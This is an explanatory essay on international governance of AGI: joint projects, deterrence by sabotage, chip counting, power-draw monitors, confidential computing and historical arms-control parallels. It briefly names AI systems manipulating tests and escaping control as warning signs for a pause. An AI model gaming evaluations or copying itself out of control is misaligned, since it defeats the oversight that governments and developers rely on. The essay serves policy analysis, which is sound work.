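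Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposed a "CERN for AI" in December 2024, named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries share. It would pool the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian effort to develop AI safely. Some Europeans use the same name for a public laboratory that would help Europe catch up with the United States, which would have nearly the opposite effect on the race because it would add a competitor. The Korea Times recommends that "middle powers" without enough computing for rival frontier models pool their resources. Pooling might give them more influence over standards, but with the European Union holding about 5% of the world's computing capacity, they could not replace the American and Chinese projects.

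The case for a joint project comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a team without competitors takes every precaution. Merging the teams also removes the unilateralist's curse, because it leaves only one developer to decide. Researchers could study each new system as they built it, so a joint project suits people who agree with Wang that safety has to be learned along the way.

The governing board would set the pace of the consortium's own work. The ban on outsiders has no natural end, which leads to the chief objection, that whoever controls the world's only AGI might be able to control the world. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered a smaller merger, of Western projects only. They found it very unclear whether merging would be good overall, but guessed that it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

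Defenders of a joint project reply that competition may concentrate power too. If a small lead is decisive, the winner of a race will control the only AGI that matters, with no constitution or board of governors in place. A joint project could divide authority. For instance, one body could train a system, another could test it, and a third could decide on its use, with several countries holding a veto at each step. These protections would have to keep working after the project succeeds, however, and a director with an obedient superintelligence might no longer need the board. The objection that a joint project concentrates power is strongest if many developers would otherwise reach AGI at about the same time and keep one another in check.

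A joint project would also teach its members how to build AGI. Particle physicists at CERN can share their results because no country could use a new particle to defeat another. If Chinese and American researchers built AGI together and their governments then fell out, each country's researchers would go home knowing how to continue alone, even if tight security kept anyone from taking the model itself.

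Goertzel's "AGI Nanny", described in 2012, would put a machine in control instead of a board. The system would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and a large number of robots, and would hold back dangerous technologies while humanity decided what to do. It would have to give up its power after a set time, such as 200 years. This deals with the danger that human guardians will break the rules, but only if somebody has already built a powerful AGI that reliably does what it should. The other designs are meant to leave time to solve that problem.

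### Deterrence without a treaty

Rival governments that trust each other too little to sign an agreement might still deter each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a government would see a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI as a threat to its survival and would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with missiles. Knowing this, neither side would try. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and believe that it already describes the position of the leading powers. They also propose keeping advanced chips and models away from terrorists and strengthening their own country's economy and armed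 forces.

This plan does not limit ordinary AI research. Each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far, and can threaten sabotage for as long as its weapons can reach the rival's data centres. The plan's main strength is that it needs no signatures, inspectors or goodwill. It could also help produce a treaty, since two governments that expect to sabotage each other's projects have a reason to agree on which projects are acceptable.

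Critics have mostly questioned whether a government would know when to act. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that much AI progress is hard to observe from outside, so a government could miss a breakthrough or attack because of a false alarm. David Abecassis, who worked on the treaty draft, argued that the plan needs clearer and earlier limits. Sabotage has to succeed before the rival's project does, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that nobody could overlook.

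Grace's game can be used to estimate roughly how reliable sabotage would have to be. At a 20% chance of disaster, a player who builds AI alone can expect 15 units of wealth, against 10 for holding back. Suppose that successful sabotage stops the project and costs the builder only the one unit it invested. Holding back is then the better choice only if sabotage works more than 83% of the time, or more than half the time if it also destroys equipment worth four units. Defenders can therefore say that deterrence doesn't need perfect information if an attack does enough damage. But greater damage also makes retaliation more likely, and both countries have nuclear weapons.

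Deterrence also does little to prevent carelessness. A government might tolerate a rival's project because it seemed too small to threaten the balance of power, but that project could still cause a catastrophe by accident. The threat of attack would not stop either side from working up to the point where it expected one.

The treaty draft is closer to deterrence than it first appears, because Scher and colleagues would let members sabotage or bomb an illegal project as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions. A government that attacked would have to explain what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and could not use the attack to take territory. The council would review the attack afterwards, and other members would promise not to retaliate if it had followed the rules. These rules might prevent some mistakes that a government acting on its own judgement would make. They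 would help less if the accused country sat on the council, where it could block a finding against itself. In a milder version that Persuasion published in June 2026, Miotti proposes that members use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside the treaty who tries to build superintelligence.

### What each design depends on

None of the five designs depends on safety being a small part of AI research. A ban could be justified even if half of all researchers worked on safety, provided they were still going to finish too late. The small share is a better argument for moving money into safety than for any of these restrictions. A joint project also doesn't require that safety research can proceed separately from AGI development. If it can't, most of the time gained by a ban or a long pause would be wasted.

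In the table, "strongly" means that the design would lose most of its point if the premise were false.

| Premise | Ban | Triggered pause | Licensing | Joint project | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is a small part of AI research | No | No | No | No | No |
| General encouragement speeds up AGI more than safety | Strongly | Partly | No | No | No |
| More competing teams take less care | No | Partly | Partly | Strongly | No |
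| Safety can advance without advancing capabilities equally | Strongly | Strongly | Partly | No | No |
| Redirecting or slowing research is worth its cost | Strongly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Restraint works only if it is coordinated | Strongly | Strongly | Strongly | Strongly | No, it relies on threats instead |

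## Whether an agreement could be verified and enforced

Even if governments are willing to slow down when their rivals do, they need a way to check that the rivals have. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this job into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer's reports about its computing are true, that the reported work is allowed, that the developer does nothing else with the chips they know about, and that it has no chips they don't know about. A government that wants to cheat needs to beat only the weakest check, so a perfect meter on every declared chip achieves little if the government can hide a data centre.

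### Counting the chips

Fewer than 20 factories can make advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so inspectors could record each new chip as it leaves the factory and follow it to a data centre. Scher and Thiergart think that governments could set up a register of chip owners and locations within a year, and that monitoring the supply chain would probably prevent secret chip production for years.

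At a registered data centre, inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose the owner declares 10,000 chips and has secretly moved 500. Inspectors who check 100 serial numbers at random have a 99% chance of finding at least one chip missing. If the owner has moved only 100, that chance falls to 63%, and inspectors need to check about 300 chips to raise it to 95%. Cameras and seals, which the IAEA already uses in nuclear plants, can then show whether anyone moves chips between visits.

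Chips already sold are harder to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. They could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Small buyers are presumably using most of those for ordinary work, but nobody can rule out a large secret cluster from these numbers alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that American export controls provide no way to check who uses a chip after its sale or whether it reached a banned buyer through a third country.

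### Finding hidden data centres

A site with 100,000 H100 chips draws about 140 megawatts, including cooling, enough for a small city. Inspectors might find it using satellite pictures, infrared images of waste heat or electricity records. A site with 1,000 chips draws about 1.4 megawatts, no more than many factories. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but that inspectors could not rule it out with full confidence.

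A treaty that allows more computation is much easier to verify. If 16 H100s need about two years to reach the main limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 1,000 need 12 days and 100,000 need about three hours. A cheat could therefore use a far smaller site than those that satellites find most easily. If the limit were a thousand times higher, 1,000 chips would need 32 years and 100,000 about four months, so inspectors could concentrate on very large sites.

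Some people worry that a government could hide a data centre under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a determined state could plausibly do this, but the cost and delay would make sense only if concealment were the main aim. Underwater microphones and small robotic submarines could help inspectors find it. An ordinary industrial building is an easier disguise, because lorries and workers come and go without attracting attention. A government could also split its training among many small sites, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings.

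### Checking what the chips do

Current rules on training runs depend on what companies report about themselves. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report runs above its own compute threshold. Ansari found that neither government had independent technical means to check the figures or detect unreported runs. Cloud providers keep detailed billing records, including chip-hours and power use, which could expose a customer's unreported run but not one that a company carried out on its own chips.

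Electrical sensors might do better. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip idled, served a small language model and trained one. A program learned what the permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It never saw an example of training, so inspectors didn't have to guess every disguise in advance. Kimpson hid training in five ways, such as alternating it with ordinary use, and the program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In a continuous test it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds. (Kimpson reports that an earlier detector, which had learned from labelled examples, caught only 43% of the training under one unfamiliar disguise.)

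The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is very good for one chip, but at the same rate a site with 100,000 chips would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need some way of combining the signals. A more serious weakness is that the monitor is calibrated on a recording of permitted work from the operator's own chip. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used for calibration, the monitor missed all of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The study also didn't test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the monitor.

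Inspectors could instead account for every chip-hour. They would compare the work the chips could have done with the work the operator reports, and repeat a sample of the reported work to check the results. But a site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so accounts accurate to 1% would leave 72,000 unexplained. Four months of those are enough to break the draft treaty's main limit. Repeating the work also requires a computer that both governments trust, which they have not built yet.

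A blunter method is to make forbidden training impractical by restricting the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers are only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and limiting the connections between groups so that only text gets through at a useful speed. They think this requires access to the building but only minor changes to existing technology. A single group of 128 H100s could still reach the draft treaty's main limit in three months, so a strict agreement would need smaller groups or further checks.

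Scher and colleagues propose that if inspectors can't verify how chips are being used, the owner should have to switch them off, and inspectors should confirm that they stay off. This is expensive because the owner loses the services those chips provide, but checking that a chip is off is easier than learning what it is calculating.

### Keeping secrets during an inspection

No company wants foreign inspectors to copy its best model. Confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips, lets one party run an agreed program on another party's private data and see only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined, and says others could use the approach at scale today. He thinks it is probably secure enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against American or Chinese government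 hackers. For state secrets, he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides guard, and he expects a fuller system to take a few years.

Past failures of security hardware support his caution. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020, and that researchers found 55 flaws in comparable Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. A flaw in a chip's physical design usually can't be repaired after manufacture, so fixing one might mean replacing millions of chips.

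The same problem affects chips that count their own calculations and stop at a limit. Ansari describes a design that spreads 10,000 tiny security circuits across a chip and takes up less than 1% of an H100. Nvidia's chips already contain counters, but they are meant for debugging, and operators can access them through the firmware. A separate secure processor, sealed in a case with an existing chip, would be quicker to introduce and easier to protect.

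Researchers are also working on narrower problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores how an operator could prove, without a processor that both sides have to trust, that a cluster ran no undeclared work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that cuts the time needed to prove that a given model produced an answer from minutes to milliseconds. The method covers only finished models, so it couldn't expose a secret training run.

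| Method | State | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips by inspection | Ready, if governments admit inspectors | None; under a year for a full register |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Ready | Little |
| Restricting connections between chips | Uses modified existing technology | Scher and Thiergart give no date |
| Current sensors | Prototype on one chip | Kimpson gives none |
| Confidential computing | On sale, but not secure against major powers | "A few years" for a fuller system, according to Harack |
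| Secure processor added to existing chips | Design | One to two years, then a year to make and fit |
| Secure location checks built into chips | Design | At least two years |
| Tamper-resistant meters built into chips | No working prototype | 18 months to four years, then about four more to spread |

Ansari, who reports the last estimate, warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated in a few places for that long. If AGI is two years away, governments would have to rely mostly on inspectors, registers and people willing to talk.

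### People who might talk

Training a frontier model takes hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. The unilateralist's curse would help inspectors here, because one person is enough to reveal a secret. With a team of 30, the chance would fall to 26%, and a government would choose those 30 carefully. Teams may also shrink as AI systems do more of the research.

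Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see what their employer has declared, meet inspectors regularly in person and collect a reward for reporting a violation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, so these agencies would probably help detect violations of an AI agreement too.

Before governments can reassure each other, they need to know what their own companies are doing. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that no US federal law requires developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The US government's main testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for the UK's AI Security Institute. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides the work among several agencies, and many of the best experts work at institutes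 that can't demand access to a model. The two governments can use their new incident channel to share only what each has found out.

### Limits on research

A person can work out a better training method with a notebook. Baker and colleagues chose to track computing because algorithms take up so little space that tracking them would be far more intrusive. Inspectors could still look for indirect signs, such as grants, job advertisements or well-known researchers who suddenly stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin to say that the Americans must be working on a bomb. But if a treaty banned publication, every researcher in the field would stop publishing, and inspectors could no longer use this as a sign of secret work.

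Testing an idea leaves evidence when the test needs many chips. Since experiments seem to use most of a leading company's research compute, a limit on chips also restricts research. It can't stop small experiments, though, and what researchers learn from them gradually makes the limit less effective.

Suppose a treaty bans training runs over 10²⁴ FLOP, and training a dangerous model would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. If better algorithms cut that requirement threefold each year, it would fall to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year, 3 × 10²⁴ after two and 10²⁴ after three. The unchanged limit would then permit the model, because training it would take 27 times less compute than when the treaty was signed.

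Published estimates of the yearly improvement range from about 1.5-fold, for small-scale experiments, to tenfold. The last column of the table shows when a hidden site could do the same work with a tenth of the chips.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | A fixed limit after three years is looser by | A site a tenth the size is enough after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold, at small scale | 3.4 times | 5.7 years |
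| 2.5-fold, at the frontier | 16 times | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 27 times | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 1,000 times | 1 year |

These estimates come from years when researchers could experiment and publish freely. If a limit on chips confined them to small experiments, the lowest rate might be the best guide, and the limit would take eight years to become 27 times looser. A ban on publication might slow progress further, but it would also hide progress from inspectors, who would then not know how far to lower the limit.

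Baker and colleagues conclude that an agreement probably cannot hold back a particular capability forever. They would use the delay it provides to study each new capability and build defences before it spreads, and they suggest that rules on chip production and expensive experiments could extend that delay. This approach suits a pause of a few years better than a ban meant to last decades.

### Earlier limits on science and weapons

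In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to put off some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared making bacteria that could spread cancer or resist antibiotics. Researchers mostly complied, although nobody inspected their laboratories. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health then made safety rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them a few years later, when the feared accidents hadn't happened.

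At Asilomar, as in the debate over AGI, researchers raised the alarm about their own work. But the biologists' field was small and relied largely on public grants, and hardly any companies stood to lose money from a delay of several months. The biologists could also contain a dangerous experiment with known methods, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. AI companies have far more to lose, and nobody has an equally dependable way to contain a superintelligence.

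The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the Asilomar meeting. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined the convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which used the new genetic methods. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

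The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet it stayed largely hidden for over a decade. The estimate of a 94% chance of a whistleblower in a team of 287 is therefore far too optimistic for a country where people fear the police and know only their own part of the work. Secret research on algorithms closely resembles the Soviet case, since small civilian laboratories can do both kinds of work and both have peaceful uses. Large training runs are easier to verify because they require unusual chips that inspectors can count.

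The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a closer match for a limit on chips. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the five recognised nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. The IAEA checks the countries without weapons through measurements, seals, cameras and visits. Nine countries have nuclear weapons now, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them in the 1970s.

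India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme, partly at a complex they had been visiting. Governments then agreed to give the IAEA wider powers. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspections made cheating slower and harder, but they couldn't stop a government that was willing to leave and accept the punishment.

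Nuclear material is easier to track than AI chips because it is radioactive, while a lost chip looks much like any other computer part. The computing needed for a given AI capability also falls to a third every year, with no similar fall in the amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required little restraint from the countries that were ahead, since they could keep their weapons, whereas a limit on AGI would require the leaders to stop. However, two countries have most of the world's AI computing, so an effective agreement could start with far fewer members.

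Governments can sign an arms agreement without any means of verifying it, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, argues that nuclear agreements became possible only once engineers had built the means to verify them. This overstates the role of technology, because governments had to want those agreements before they would admit inspectors. Verification had more effect on whether the agreements worked than on whether governments signed them.

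Human cloning seems the most encouraging case. Dozens of countries banned it after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Nobody has credibly shown a cloned baby, although Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. But the United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration in 2005, the United States still has no federal ban, and no international body checks whether anyone is cloning people.

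Few people want a human clone, the procedure carries a high risk of miscarriage and deformity, and a country with cloned citizens gains no advantage over its neighbours. Cloning therefore shows only that scientists and governments can leave a technology alone when they would gain little from it. Gene editing is a less comforting case. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, despite a broad consensus against it. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, but by then the girls had been born. Punishing someone afterwards would be of little use if they had launched a dangerous AGI.

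### Whether cheating would pay

Shlomit Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries can make a safety pact without that trust. They needn't agree on privacy, censorship or military AI, because neither gains from losing control of a system that copies itself or helps someone make a biological weapon.

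Wagman's pact is a form of triggered pause. Governments would agree on early warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, increasingly skilful manipulation of tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. When those signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or stop specified work. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Inspectors only have to make cheating easy enough to detect, and governments have to make its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is the better choice.

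The detection rate an agreement needs depends on how much a government would gain from cheating and lose from getting caught. If it gains G from a successful secret project and loses L if caught, it expects to lose by cheating when the chance of getting caught is above G/(G + L). If the gain and the penalty are equal, inspectors need to catch just over half of all attempts. If the gain is ten times the penalty, they need to catch about 91%, and if it is a hundred times the penalty, about 99%.

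Critics think AGI is that kind of prize. David Sacks, whom the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) describes as a top AI adviser to Trump, said that China had "already rejected" slowing down. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, and he warned against handing China the win. The argument is strongest if AGI would put its owner beyond punishment, because cheats could then be punished only if they were caught in time. Chinese officials have the same reason to suspect a secret American project.

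Inspectors can count chips and watch large data centres with existing methods if governments let them in, so Sacks goes too far when he says that nobody can verify anything. The longer a secret project runs, the more likely it is to be found. If inspectors and spies have an independent 30% chance of finding it each year, they have a 51% chance of finding it within two years and an 83% chance within five. Scher and Thiergart think verification should aim to make a forbidden training run take over a hundred times as long. A three-month run would then take over 25 years, which would give inspectors plenty of time to find it, though better algorithms would shorten the run again.

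As in Grace's game, a government also has less reason to cheat the greater it thinks the risk is. Sacks's objection is therefore hardest to answer when one government thinks AGI is safe and the other doesn't.

Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, models the penalties on those in finance because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure, whereas nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities. Under the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) system, experts review each country's controls, and countries with weak controls face consequences. More than 120 countries have adopted its rules on cryptocurrency. Under a similar system for AI, companies and countries that met the standards would gain trust and access to markets, while those that didn't would face rising costs.

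She calls the system far from perfect, and criminals still launder money. A financial system can survive a good deal of laundering, but a single unsafe AGI might be catastrophic. The threat of exclusion from markets is also weaker against the United States or China than against a small country, because excluding either would hurt its trading partners too. Wagman concedes that the two would first need to reach an understanding with each other, and proposes using a broader coalition such as the G20 to keep up the pressure.

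Governments would also have to decide how to respond to inconclusive evidence, since clear proof of cheating will be rare. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with questions and focused investigations, then demanding more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the suspected chips. For serious violations they list sanctions, export controls and attacks on the facilities. The IAEA leaves punishment to governments. It reports to them mainly through the Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes.

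Chips could enforce some rules automatically if they stopped working without a regularly renewed licence. This would work in hidden data centres as well as known ones. But whoever issued the licences could disrupt another country's economy by withholding them, so Baker and colleagues mention requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Neither the US nor China is likely to accept such a mechanism soon.

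Brookings, a research institute in Washington, recommends that the two sides gradually restore a minimum of trust before taking up red lines and restrictions on releases. They would start by sharing methods for dealing with narrow technical risks. The ozone treaties show that a weak agreement can become a strong one. According to The Korea Times, the Vienna Convention of 1985 established common definitions and a forum for comparing data, but set no limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Seven weeks later, researchers published the discovery of the ozone hole, and two years after that, governments agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. They could wait for that evidence because the damage was gradual and the ozone layer could recover.
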